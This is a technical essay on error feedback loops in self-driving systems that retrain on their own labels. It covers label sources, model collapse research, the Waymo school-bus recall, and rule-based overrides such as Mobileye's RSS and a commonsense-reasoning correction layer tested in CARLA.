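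The same paper shows a weakness in the small model, in which only the product of p and e matters. Adam and colleagues compared two models, one with a 20% false-alarm rate where half the errors became labels, and one with a 10% rate where all of them did. Both added roughly the same number of wrong labels at the first update, but the model with the lower false-alarm rate deteriorated considerably more. Raising the threshold removes the low-confidence false alarms and leaves the confident ones, while random correction removes some of each. Having an annotator correct a random half of a detector's errors may therefore help more than halving them with a stricter threshold.

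Larger networks deteriorated more once enough labels were wrong. The group tested five models, from a logistic regression with no hidden layers to a network with four. At an initial false-alarm rate of 10%, size made no clear difference. At 20%, the logistic regression lost little performance, while the four-layer network deteriorated much faster. With clean labels, the four-layer network would have overtaken the logistic regression after a few years. Two standard regularisation methods substantially reduced the damage: dropout, which switches off random units during training, and weight decay, which penalises large parameters.

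Taori and Hashimoto took the opposite approach, making their language model more stable by deliberately overfitting it. With five times as much training, the final number of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8, though the text became less coherent and the model memorised more. Overfitting makes a model reproduce the mix in its training data, which helps when it would otherwise give the most probable answer too often. In the hospital simulation, however, the wrong labels are already in the data, concentrated where the previous model erred, and a flexible network learns them. A detector that trains on its own wet-lens misses has the same problem, so limiting how closely it fits the data is probably the better choice.

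How well old, clean data protect a model also depends on how often developers update it. On the income data, the group started with 5,000 samples and updated the model after every 500, 1,000 or 2,500 new ones. When they kept all earlier data, the update frequency made no significant difference. With a sliding window, which drops the oldest samples as new ones arrive, frequent updates did clearly more harm once the original data had left the window. In the 2020 experiments, refitting on the past year alone was among the worst strategies, even though earlier research on clean labels had recommended it. The worst was a single training step on the newest batch. A developer who replaces the fleet's cameras has a good reason to retire old recordings, but loses this protection by doing so.

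The 2022 paper reports that label errors made by a model are harder to spot than random ones, based on tests with 200 new samples. The group ranked suspicious labels by the model's confidence, by the effect of leaving each sample out, and by Data Shapley, which averages that effect over many subsets of the data. On the income data, all three methods beat chance at finding random errors, but on the credit data, none beat chance at finding the errors that the model had caused.

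A much cruder method worked best on the hospital data, which was to discard every new sample that the model had classed as positive, rightly or wrongly. Reweighting samples against a clean validation set also helped, but it slowed learning when there was no loop to correct. To detect a loop, the 2020 paper suggests comparing how many positively labelled cases the model also predicts as positive before and after deployment. A significant rise suggests that the model's predictions have begun to influence the labels.

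### When the output is a number

Planners also produce quantities, such as a speed or a stopping position. In *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024) study models that predict quantities by examining the gap between each recorded value and the model's prediction. They prove that, under certain conditions, repeated retraining makes these gaps either shrink to zero or spread without bound.

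Their experiments used linear regression on artificial datasets of 2,000 examples. The usage parameter sets how often a prediction replaces the original value in the data, and the adherence parameter sets how much random scatter the replacement has. When predictions replaced every value, the gaps shrank toward zero without scatter but kept widening with heavy scatter. With a usage of 10% and moderate scatter, the gaps stayed about the same.

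A planner's measured error can shrink without its driving getting better. Suppose a planner habitually stops half a metre past the line, and the log supplies these stops as training targets. Its measured error can fall to zero while it still stops past the line. A good score on self-labelled test cases can be misleading in the same way.

### Cases in which self-labelling helps

Training a model on its own labels is also an established way to improve it. In *self-training*, developers train a model on a small labelled set, use it to label new data, and retrain it on both. The labels it assigns are called pseudo-labels, and developers usually keep only those that the model assigns with high confidence.

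Doak, Smith and Ingram tested this over repeated updates in *Self-Updating Models with Error Remediation* (2020). On an artificial task with 20 labelled points, the self-updating model gained more than 2% in accuracy over a fixed one. They then trained a model to find ships in satellite images, using a single round of self-labelling. This raised accuracy by about 10% when only 5 to 10% of the images had labels at the start, and by less when more of them did.

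The small model leaves out this benefit because it treats b as fixed. New examples can lower b even if some of their labels are wrong. Suppose that a developer who uses only independent labels has an error rate of 2%, and that adding self-labelled data would reduce c to 20%. With p at 0.1, adding the data lowers the long-run error rate if it brings b below 1.84%. With p at 1, it has to bring b below 0.4%. Self-training can therefore reduce errors or amplify them, depending on how many errors survive correction and how much the system can still learn from new data.

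Confidence filtering lowers p because it excludes doubtful labels from the training set. But it keeps the confident mistakes, which appear to have done more damage in the hospital simulation. Doak and colleagues warn that a model can be confident about an input far from anything in its training data, where its confidence ought to be low. The choice of starting labels also affected accuracy, which fell by about 15% on the artificial task when they drew a different set that left some regions with no labels.

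Their system includes a corrector that tries to fix the model's labels before retraining. It improved results when they added 20% random label noise, but they identify a weakness called model coupling. If the corrector learns from the same view of the data as the model, the two can end up agreeing almost everywhere, leaving nothing to correct. They suggest building the corrector on different data or different features. For the wet-lens images, it could use a label derived from a map of traffic signals combined with the signal timing.

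In driving, pseudo-labels offer the most benefit in the same conditions where they carry the most risk. A company with millions of labelled images of dry daytime junctions has little to gain from adding pseudo-labels for more of them. It has more to gain from pseudo-labels for a new city or unusual weather, but the model makes more mistakes there and has fewer correct labels to outweigh those mistakes.

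Newer research has produced mixed results. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-made text in training data, cites work in which models improve on synthetic data with the help of a verification signal, a correction step between generations, or reliable human selection. It also cites studies in which the gains from further training reversed, or in which models could improve themselves only to a limited extent. According to *SynthSentry*, the successful methods assume that the developer controls the loop, knows which model produced the data, or has correct labels. A driving company usually meets the first two conditions for its own logs. Correct labels are harder to get, and the outcome in the small model depends heavily on them.

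### Model collapse

Research on generative models describes a related problem, *model collapse*, in which a model trains on its own output and that output gradually becomes less like the original data. *Context Collapse* (2026) distinguishes an early stage, when rare cases disappear, from a late stage, when the output has lost most of its variety. Driving logs are only partly similar, because a self-labelling detector works on real images and generates only the labels. The wet-lens images stay in the dataset, but their correct labels can disappear. Training on scenes from a generative simulator could cause model collapse in its original form.

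The effect of repeated retraining depends strongly on whether new data replace the old data or are added to them. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, proves that collapse is unavoidable for bell-curve (Gaussian) data when synthetic samples completely replace the real ones. The minimum damage at first grows with the square of the number of generations. According to the thesis, keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) finds that accumulating real data in each generation can mitigate collapse. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a generator of the type used for images remained stable when 90% of its training data in every round was fresh.

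However, *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain regularity conditions. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a 2024 result by Dohmatob and colleagues in which collapse persists even when developers mix real and synthetic data. According to *Context Collapse*, as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model's progress.

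That figure conflicts less with the stable generator than it appears to, because a model can stop improving with more data without getting worse. In the small model, a self-labelled share of 0.1% raises a 2% error rate only to 2.002%. The same share could still matter a great deal to a developer who expects more and more data to push the error toward zero.

In a driving programme, the equivalent of the real or fresh data in these papers is data with independent labels. A new recording from the street doesn't count if the detector labelled it. This distinction matters more as a fleet grows, because self-labelled data become plentiful while human annotation remains slow and expensive. *ForTIFAI* (2025) builds this imbalance into its test of model collapse. Real data keep accumulating over six stages, but their share of the training set falls from 100% to 50%, 33%, 25%, 20% and 15%.

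Taori and Hashimoto's bound assumes that the proportion of human labels stays constant, so it does not apply when that proportion falls. In the small model with p = 1 and b = 2%, the error settles at 4% when half of the labels are independent and at about 13% when only 15% are. A developer who doubles the self-labelled data has to double the independent labels to keep their share constant, including those for rare conditions such as a wet lens.

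## Where driving labels come from, and which sources let errors back in

A label can break an error feedback loop only if it doesn't depend on the mistake it is meant to correct. An annotator's reading of a clear frame meets this condition, but a copy of the detector's output does not. Driving companies also use several kinds of label between these extremes, and each lets errors back in in a different way.

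| Source of the label | What it usually labels | How an error can return |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotation | Objects and signals | The scene never reaches an annotator, or the annotator accepts a pre-filled answer |
| Human driving | Planning decisions | The recording includes stretches that the system drove |
| The recorded future | Movements of other road users | The recorded movements come from a faulty detector |
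| A larger offline model | Objects, signals and movements | The offline model fails on the same images |
| The car's own trajectory | Planning decisions | A bad decision gets through the filter |
| Shadow mode | Whatever the active driver did | The active driver is an earlier version of the system |

### Annotators and human drivers

Motional's engineers send a scene to human annotators if the car detected something badly, but software produces the label if the car misjudged what someone would do next. This division is sensible because a person can tell that a figure in a feather costume on the Las Vegas Strip is a pedestrian, while the recording already shows whether that pedestrian later stepped into the road.

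Annotators can correct only the scenes that reach them. Motional's engineers find candidates by querying the drive logs, for example for jaywalking pedestrians close to the car whose movements the system predicted poorly. A query can match only what the log contains. A pedestrian half hidden between parked cars usually comes into full view as the car draws level, so later log entries show that the system detected them late. If the detector never registered a red light during the approach, a search for red lights will not return the scene. Engineers then need another clue to find it, such as a map that shows a signal at that junction, a radar track of cross traffic, or a complaint.

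For planning decisions, the traditional label is what a human driver did. *Closing The Loop To Travel Back And Help AVs Plan Better* (Dicle, 2023) describes a training method that Motional was developing for its planner. The planner drives a simulated car for a number of time steps, and the loss is the difference between the car's position and data from expert human drivers. The simulator is differentiable, so the software can calculate how a small change in each earlier decision would have changed the final position. Training can therefore correct an earlier mistake, such as a late turn of the wheel that eventually put the car on the kerb. As in DAgger, the planner's mistakes determine where the car ends up, but the labels come from people. Motional has also published 1,500 hours of human driving as a dataset named nuPlan.

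A planner trained on human drivers who roll through stop signs will learn to roll through them too. Bad habits like this set a floor under the planner's error rate. But they don't depend on the planner's last release, so the errors they cause shouldn't build up from one update to the next.

That protection depends on a person actually having driven. In a car with driver assistance, the software may steer for an hour while the person behind the wheel only supervises. Suppose it keeps the car 30 centimetres too close to the kerb, and the driver is slightly annoyed but doesn't correct it. If the developer labels the whole trip as human driving, the software's own steering becomes the expert label. A dataset in which the software steered 40% of the time has at most 60% independent steering labels. The log therefore has to record who or what was in control at each moment. Cases where the driver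 does take over need separate treatment and are covered in a later section.

### The recorded future

A prediction about what another road user will do can be checked a few seconds later against what they did. Suppose a car is waiting to turn across the robotaxi's path, and the predictor gives a probability of 0.1 that it will turn. If the car then turns, the log records its path, and software can attach the label "turned" to the earlier moment. Training on that label raises the predicted probability. If the predictor makes the same mistake at a thousand junctions, the fleet records a thousand labels that contradict it.

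Prediction errors largely correct themselves for this reason. In the small model, p is close to zero because the predictor's output isn't used to make the label. The method is also cheap because it needs no annotator, and it improves as the fleet drives more.

Taking prediction labels from recorded movements works less well where those records are wrong. The log contains only the positions that a perception system assigned to the objects it found. If the detector loses a cyclist behind a van and then registers a new one on the other side, the log shows one cyclist vanishing and another appearing, and a predictor trained on it learns something false about cyclists. If the detector misses the cyclist altogether, there is no prediction to correct. Motional therefore takes its automatic prediction labels from a high-quality offline perception system instead of the one in the car, so the offline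 system has to get the movements right.

Each recording also shows only one of the possible outcomes. If waiting cars turn in one such situation out of ten, a forecast of 0.1 is right, even though it looks badly wrong when a car does turn. This evens out over a representative sample, but it wouldn't if engineers trained the predictor only on cases where its forecast looked wrong. The predictor would learn that half-hidden pedestrians usually step out, and the car would brake for people who were just standing on the pavement. This is a good reason to test on the general dataset as well as on the specific problem, as Motional does. The recorded future also includes the robotaxi's influence on other drivers, so the earlier caution about a driver who "gave way" because he had no choice still applies.

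The recorded future helps planning much less, because it contains no better decision to learn from. If a car runs a red light at an empty junction, the recording of what happens next provides no correction.

### Larger models as annotators

Besides its size and extra time, an auto-labeller has the advantage of hindsight, because it works on a finished recording. If a van hides a pedestrian who comes into plain view two seconds later, the auto-labeller can trace the movement back and mark the person in the earlier frames too. Waymo includes "advanced auto-labelers" in its 2026 account of how it turns selected driving data into training data, but it doesn't specify which labels they produce or how often people check them.

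A high accuracy score does not show whether these labels are independent. Suppose a fleet passes 10,000 red lights, the on-board detector misses 200 of them, and the offline model misses 100, which makes the offline model 99% accurate. If its misses are unrelated to the detector's, about two of the detector's 200 misses will keep a false label, and p is 0.01. If 80 of the offline model's 100 misses are among the detector's 200, p is 0.4, even though the model is still 99% accurate.

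The detector and the auto-labeller are likely to share some errors, because both may use the same camera and both may have learned from the same older recordings, in which wet lenses were rare. Hindsight helps the auto-labeller if the lens was dry earlier in the approach, but not if it stayed wet throughout. Lidar can measure the shape of a traffic signal but is of little use for telling which lamp is lit. A developer can estimate the overlap by having annotators label a random sample without seeing either model's output, then counting how many of the detector's errors the auto-labeller repeated. The developer needs to count separately for each difficult condition, because a wet lens barely affects the overall average.

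Strictly, an offline model that never changes does not create an error feedback loop. Its labels would be wrong even if the detector in the car were perfect, so its errors persist but do not reinforce themselves. A loop forms when developers also retrain the offline model on labels produced by it or its descendants. A company that distils small on-board models from large ones should therefore check where the large model's labels come from. If they come from its previous version, the loop is in the large model's training, and the on-board model inherits the resulting errors.

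### When the car's own driving becomes the target

Planning errors re-enter training most directly when a system learns to imitate its own trajectories, because training then treats whatever the car did as correct. It is hard to establish whether robotaxi companies do this, even for Waymo, which has published the most detailed account among the companies considered here.

In December 2025, Waymo described a process that replaces the driving flagged by the Critic with improved alternatives and trains the Driver, Waymo's driving software, on them. The labels in flagged cases therefore differ from what the car did, which breaks the feedback loop as long as the alternatives are better. Waymo does not explain how it produces the alternatives.

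Waymo has not made public whether it trains its planner to imitate the driving that the Critic doesn't flag, or what filter that driving would have to pass. Waymo says it integrates its autonomous data "directly" into its flywheel, and it wrote on an earlier page that the models can learn and improve with every mile the vehicles drive (Waymo, 2024). This could mean that the planner imitates its own unflagged driving. Waymo could equally be using those miles to train predictors on other people's behaviour, build simulated scenarios, or set up situations for reinforcement learning, none of which requires the car's own trajectory to be the label.

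If they did, the Critic would be the filter, and p would be the share of bad decisions that it fails to catch. Suppose that a planner makes 1,000 bad decisions, of which 900 are needlessly hard stops and 100 are departures from a stopped school bus before it is safe to go. If the Critic catches 95% of the hard stops but only 10% of the early departures, it catches 865 of the 1,000 errors. Two-thirds of the 135 that remain are early departures, for which p is 0.9. Hard braking is easy to find in a log because it shows up in the car's acceleration, but recognizing a smooth departure as an error requires knowing that the bus still had its stop arm out.

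The Critic may also not be independent of the Driver. Waymo adapts one Foundation Model to create the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic. If that model represents the lights on a school bus poorly, the Driver may leave too early and the Critic may miss the mistake. The Critic also checks repairs in simulation, and its larger version helps build evaluation datasets automatically. An error that the Critic can't recognise could therefore get through selection, labelling and testing.

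Waymo recognizes the general danger, warning in a 2026 post that without a "robust and discerning Critic", the Driver risks "grading its own homework". There is reason to think the Critic does better than the planner it judges, because, like an auto-labeller, it works on finished recordings and can check the driving against the explicit objects and road layouts in them. Waymo also uses feedback from riders and communities to find problems, and relies on expert human judgment when deciding on a release. These outside sources matter most for planning errors without visible consequences, because a passenger or a bus driver may notice an error that every model in the family missed.

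### Shadow mode

A model in *shadow mode* runs on live sensor data but doesn't control the car. Software compares its outputs with what the driver does and saves the disagreements. At the rainy junction, a human driver stops while the shadow planner's output is to drive on. The disagreement flags the scene for engineers, and the driver's stop provides a label independent of the model.

This comparison works because a person is driving. In a robotaxi, the active driver is the released version of the software, so the comparison can be misleading. Suppose a candidate version has learned to recognise red lights through a wet lens. It proposes to stop, the released version drives on, and a pipeline that treats the active driver as correct counts the improvement as an error. A robotaxi company can still use shadow mode to find scenes where two versions disagree, but it needs another source to decide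 which was right. Shadow mode also won't flag a scene where both versions miss the light, because they don't disagree.

The comparison is also valid only briefly. Once the human driver brakes, the shadow planner receives images from a car that is slowing down, so nobody learns how the planner would have handled the middle of the junction.

Tesla gave an early public account of shadow mode at an investor event in April 2019. Andrej Karpathy, then its director of AI, described a detector for cars about to cut into the lane. Customers' cars sent in recordings of cut-ins, and software labelled the earlier frames by what the other car did later. Tesla then ran the detector in shadow mode and added the cases it got wrong to the training data. Karpathy also described learning to choose paths from how customers steered. These labels came from later events in the recordings and from people, which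 are fairly safe sources. At another event in August 2021, Tesla described large offline networks that label recorded clips, which introduces the problem of shared errors.

Other developers have described similar mixtures. Cruise said in 2020 that it compared its predictions with what road users then did and labelled the misses automatically. Wayve's early research used human demonstrations for city driving, and in a 2018 experiment it rewarded the model for the distance covered before the safety driver intervened. Nvidia researchers used human steering as the label in 2016. In 2025 the company presented Alpamayo-R1, a driving model that also trains on written explanations of driving decisions, which Nvidia produces through automatic labelling and human work.

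These research results and presentations, several of them many years old, do not establish what the companies' production systems train on in late 2026, or whether any of them now imitates its own driving.

### Waymo vehicles and stopped school buses

US regulators have unusually detailed records of one error that persisted after a software update. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and to stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin repeatedly failed to do so. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

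Waymo explained this in a recall filing of 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. Waymo's software has features that keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. In some encounters, a car that was stopping or had stopped for a bus calculated that it might be in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out. The features already existed, but the behaviour appeared only with a release dated 20 August, which changed how the software predicted others' intentions. That release reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

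Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then drove on. Engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a fix that stops the software from prioritizing clearing the way over staying stopped.

The violations continued. In a letter, the city's school district, Austin ISD (2025), counted 19 since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five of them came after Waymo said on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update, but that can't explain the twentieth citation, which Community Impact (2025) dates to 1 December, two weeks after the installation was complete. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that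 the district had documented 23 incidents by late January. By 9 March the district had issued 25 tickets, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

If violations and tickets are roughly the same thing, Austin's figures suggest that the update helped. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an NHTSA email sent to Waymo on 24 November, mentions the letter that gave the count of 19. Six more followed in the next 15 weeks, or 0.4 a week. That is about a quarter of the earlier rate, although the school holidays account for some of the drop.

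On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said the remedy was complete, and that the agency has yet to determine their causes. Most of Austin's tickets came before then, so NHTSA must be counting other incidents. In The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), Waymo replies that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. Its vehicles may still have committed violations since then, because a citation requires somebody to record the violation and the police to act on it.

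Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the school district's police, told The Texas Tribune that the cars "were not learning", whereas human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket. An error feedback loop could explain why the error persisted, but at least four other explanations are plausible.

Waymo's own explanation is a fault in one release, in which a new prediction method interacted badly with an older feature. The sudden start in September fits this better than it fits a feedback loop, which would normally need several rounds of retraining to build up. But the fault probably doesn't explain every violation. Waymo linked only 12 citations to this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, while Austin alone had counted 19 violations by late November. Blad also reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025, without individual dates. The August release can't have caused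 any that came before it.

A detector trained on too few buses of a certain kind will keep making mistakes even if all its labels are correct. In December, Waymo collected data on the Austin district's school buses, apparently to help its cars recognise and respond to their signals. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) quotes the company on the "data collection of various light patterns and conditions", which suggests that poor recognition was part of the reason the cars failed to stop.

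A person can override a correct decision by the driving software with a wrong one. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes an incident on 12 January 2026 in which an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

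Waymo's cars may have encountered more school buses as the fleet grew. NHTSA estimated the fleet at 2,000 vehicles in October 2025, and the recall two months later covered about 3,000. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, says the cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week and is confident that they do better around buses than human drivers. Neither Blad nor Lung and Carlson report a violation rate per encounter from him, and without one, we can't tell from the number of violations whether the software was getting better or worse.

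Nothing in the regulators' documents indicates that a feedback loop occurred, though one remains possible in principle. Passing a bus without hitting anyone is a planning error with no visible consequence, and if such passes had entered the training data as good driving, later versions would have learned to repeat them. Waymo was aware of the problem, since its monitoring also caught the event of 22 September, for which the police never issued a citation. To determine whether a loop occurred, Waymo would have to train a version without its own bus encounters and compare it with the existing one, or at least disclose which labels those encounters received.

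The January incident also shows how several of the usual label sources can fail on the same scene. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them while the Waymo car was waiting. A predictor trained on the recorded future would correctly learn that drivers often do this, but a planner trained to imitate those drivers would learn to pass the bus too. If a pipeline stored the agent's "No" as the label for the bus's lights, the detector would learn that flashing lights are inactive, though there is no sign that Waymo uses such answers this way. The bus's own cameras, which film vehicles that pass the stop arm, provided a record independent of Waymo's software and staff.

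None of these regulatory documents or the company accounts above describes a production fleet that entrenched an error through its own labels. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because outsiders would need to know where each release's labels came from to detect such a case, and no company discussed here has published that.

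## What a rule-based correction does and does not show

The rule that stops the car at the rainy junction uses radar instead of the camera and is not trained on the fleet's logs, so it seems to be an independent source that could break an error feedback loop. However, a rule can contradict a learned component in several ways, and most of these contradictions give a developer less information than a label would.

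### The parts of an override

An override consists of a proposed output, a trigger and an executed output. The trigger is the condition that causes the executed output to replace the proposed one. At the rainy junction, the trigger is a radar track that crosses the planned path.

A stop looks the same in the speed record whatever triggered it, so the trigger is easy to neglect. The car might have stopped because of cross traffic, low detector confidence, or a loss of power to a radar unit. Only a stop for cross traffic is evidence that driving on would have been dangerous.

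Overrides also differ in what they replace. A *perception correction* replaces a statement about the world, such as changing "no red light" to "red light". This is the most informative kind of override because it has the form of a label. Here there are only two possible answers, so rejecting one supplies the other. *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification*, by Xi, Scaria and colleagues, classifies GPS tracks by five modes of travel: walking, cycling, driving, bus and train. It uses one set of rules to detect errors and another to correct them. When a detection rule rejects "bus", the answer becomes "unknown" and four possibilities remain, so a correction rule is needed to supply a new answer. The software learns these rules from data, but the distinction also applies to hand-written rules.

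A *veto* blocks an action, such as entering the junction. It shows that the proposed action broke a rule, but not which of the remaining actions was best. The car could have stopped at the line, crept forward for a better view or turned off. A veto also doesn't show which component was at fault. At the rainy junction, the detector made the mistake, and the planner acted reasonably on its false report. Schwiger (2026), in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, relays an example from the head of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving technology. When a police officer blocks a lane and signals a car to wait or change course, a safety system can prevent the car from hitting the officer, but working out what the officer wants takes a different kind of understanding.

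A *fallback* substitutes a ready-made action, such as stopping in the lane. Designers choose it because it is tolerable in most situations, but it may not be the best action in a particular one. For example, a car that stops in its lane just past the stop line may block the cross traffic that the stop was meant to avoid. The executed output can therefore be poor even when the proposed one was clearly wrong. A developer who wants to train on overrides first has to know which kind of override each one was.

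Once a rule has replaced an action, nobody can observe what that action would have led to. If the rule stops the car, the log can't show whether the car would otherwise have hit the cross traffic, passed through a gap or escaped because another driver braked. If 70 of 100 such stops prevent a collision and 30 are needless, the log may contain 100 uneventful stops. Engineers can simulate the missing outcomes, but the results depend on how they make the simulated drivers react. Perception corrections are easier to check, because the colour of a signal doesn't depend on what the car did next.

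### Inferring a red light from other cars

Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the University of Texas at Dallas ran the most detailed test of perception corrections among the work considered here. In *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, presented at a logic-programming conference in 2025, they put a layer of logic rules on top of several neural networks in CARLA, an open driving simulator. The rules imitate human drivers, who can often tell from the surrounding traffic that a light must be red, even if they have misread the signal.

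One network uses the front camera image to determine whether a red light applies to the car. A second combines the images from six cameras into a view from above that covers 100 by 100 metres. A third uses that view to classify what each nearby vehicle is doing, such as turning left or changing lanes. If at least two vehicles do the same thing in nearly the same place within 20 seconds, the software treats this as collective behaviour.

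The system then uses the rules to check for contradictions. A single car crossing ahead might be running a red light, but a group of cars probably isn't. If a group crosses the junction and the self-driving car is not part of it, the system infers that its own light is red. It can also infer this from a stopped vehicle at the front of the queue. When the rules and the camera network give different answers, the system uses the answer from the rules.

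In the first experiment, the rules were always active. The group made recordings in four simulated towns, with 100 or 200 other vehicles, and compared the camera network alone (the baseline) with the network plus rules (the hybrid). Recall here is the share of red-light frames that the system identified correctly.

| Recording | Accuracy, baseline | Accuracy, hybrid | Recall, baseline | Recall, hybrid |
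|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1, 100 vehicles | 48% | 85% | 14% | 99% |
| Town 1, 200 vehicles | 76% | 84% | 41% | 73% |
| Town 2, 100 vehicles | 24% | 67% | 5% | 66% |
| Town 2, 200 vehicles | 51% | 84% | 15% | 94% |
| Town 3, 100 vehicles | 41% | 55% | 5% | 63% |
| Town 3, 200 vehicles | 26% | 81% | 10% | 84% |
| Town 4, 100 vehicles | 35% | 41% | 8% | 21% |
| Town 4, 200 vehicles | 63% | 69% | 12% | 32% |

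Accuracy rose in every recording, by between 5 and 56 percentage points. The recording in the first row resembles the rainy junction example because it was raining and the rules caught red lights that the network had missed. (The group's reported precision and recall for this row imply a hybrid accuracy of about 95%, so the 85% may be a misprint.) In three of the four towns, the hybrid was more accurate with 200 vehicles than with 100, as expected, because the rules depend on observations of other cars.

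These gains are less impressive than they look because the baseline was so weak. The reported scores imply that about 78% of the frames in Town 2 with 100 vehicles had a red light, so a program that always output "red" would have been more accurate than both the network (24%) and the hybrid (67%). It would also have been more accurate than the hybrid in Towns 3 and 4 with 100 vehicles. The experiment shows that rules can improve a very poor detector, but gives little evidence of how much they would improve a good one.

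The choice of frames matters even more in the second task, which was to notice a stopped vehicle blocking the road. The rules report an obstacle when a group of cars changes lanes and there is no junction nearby to explain it. The baseline found the obstacle in between 23% and 93% of frames, depending on the recording, and the hybrid found it in every frame of all four recordings. But every frame contained an obstruction, and there was always a collective lane change. False alarms were therefore impossible, and the perfect scores don't measure how often the rules would misfire on an ordinary road. Several drivers moving left to overtake a slow lorry could trigger the same rule.

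Kimbrell and colleagues then tried applying the rules only when the network was uncertain, which saves computation. They used two measures of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is high when even the network's most probable answer has a low probability. *Epistemic* uncertainty is high when there is little evidence for any answer, as may happen with an object that was absent from the training data. They calculate epistemic uncertainty as the number of possible answers divided by the total evidence. With four possible answers, total evidence of 8 gives an uncertainty of 0.5, and total evidence of 80 gives 0.05.

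For the traffic lights, the group added noise to the detector and used aleatoric uncertainty to decide when to apply the rules. Accuracy rose from 64% to 96% in Town 1, from 61% to 83% in Town 2, from 62% to 84% in Town 3 and from 79% to 94% in Town 5. The baseline's reports of red lights were nearly always right, but it missed many lights, and the missed frames often had high uncertainty. These baselines were much better than most of those in the first experiment, so the results don't show that applying the rules selectively works better than applying them all the time. Selective use also can't correct errors the detector makes with low uncertainty, because they don't trigger the rules.

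The obstacles in this experiment were animals, which the network had never seen in training. Few frames contained one, so the test was closer to real driving than the recordings with an obstruction in every frame. The baseline found none of the animals. The hybrid found them in 29% of the frames that contained one in Town 3 and 33% in Town 4, but overall accuracy rose only from 93% to 95% in Town 3 and from 94% to 96% in Town 4. Kimbrell and colleagues attribute the remaining misses to imperfect uncertainty estimates, which did not trigger the rules in some frames with an animal.

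The rules themselves were right about 70% to 95% of the time, and even this range comes from favourable conditions. The group scored the traffic-light rules only in frames with a junction and some collective behaviour, and left out the first few frames after a light turned green. The cars ahead may still be stopped then, so a rule that infers a red light from stopped cars is especially likely to be wrong.

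When a rule applies and wins every disagreement with the detector, the final answer is always the rule's, so the hybrid is exactly as accurate as the rule in those frames. If a rule that is right 70% of the time overrules a detector that is right 90% of the time, accuracy falls to 70%. The correction therefore doesn't guarantee better accuracy, although Kimbrell and colleagues claim that their approach will "always show an improvement". The system improved in these tests because the detectors were usually less accurate than the rules.

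The group values the separation between the two layers because engineers can adjust the rules without changing the network, which is a practical advantage. But the group didn't retrain a network on the corrected outputs, so the results don't show whether such corrections would weaken an error feedback loop. The group also ran all its tests in simulation and leaves real-world data for future work.

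### Rule-based layers in production and announced systems

Commercial systems mostly use vetoes and fallbacks. Among the three companies considered here, Mobileye has the rules that are easiest to write down. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, set out to define minimum safety requirements for every self-driving car and a way to verify them. The resulting model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety or RSS, includes a rule for following another car. In its standard form, the minimum distance is

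d_min = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B,

or zero if this comes out negative. The rear car travels at speed vᵣ and the front car at v_f. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at B. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, may accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at b or harder. With both cars at 15 metres per second, a response time of 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the minimum distance is about 26 metres. According to Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, the car brakes as soon as the gap falls below the minimum, and continues until it has restored the gap or come to a stop. Trigger and executed output are both unambiguous.

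Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes RSS as a set of core safety principles that "don't need to be learned", within a system that otherwise combines several learned models. These are part of a wider arrangement called Primary-Guardian-Fallback, in which the guardian checks the primary system's output and the fallback takes over if the guardian rejects it. According to *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*, Driving Vision News' report from the CES trade show in January 2025, the aim is that the whole fails only if at least two of the subsystems go wrong.

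The chip company NVIDIA sells a similar arrangement to carmakers. In a product brief, NVIDIA (2025) shows an end-to-end driving model beside a modular stack. Safety guardrails and a check for anomalies and uncertainty determine whether the car follows a "validated" plan from the end-to-end model or a fallback plan. NVIDIA says the Mercedes-Benz CLA pairs its learned system with a "parallel classical safety stack" in this way. In 2026, NVIDIA described the guardrails in its Halos operating system for robotaxis as "deterministic, rule-based functions", including automatic emergency braking and collision warnings. It also listed "world model perception" among these functions, but that almost certainly requires more than hand-written rules.

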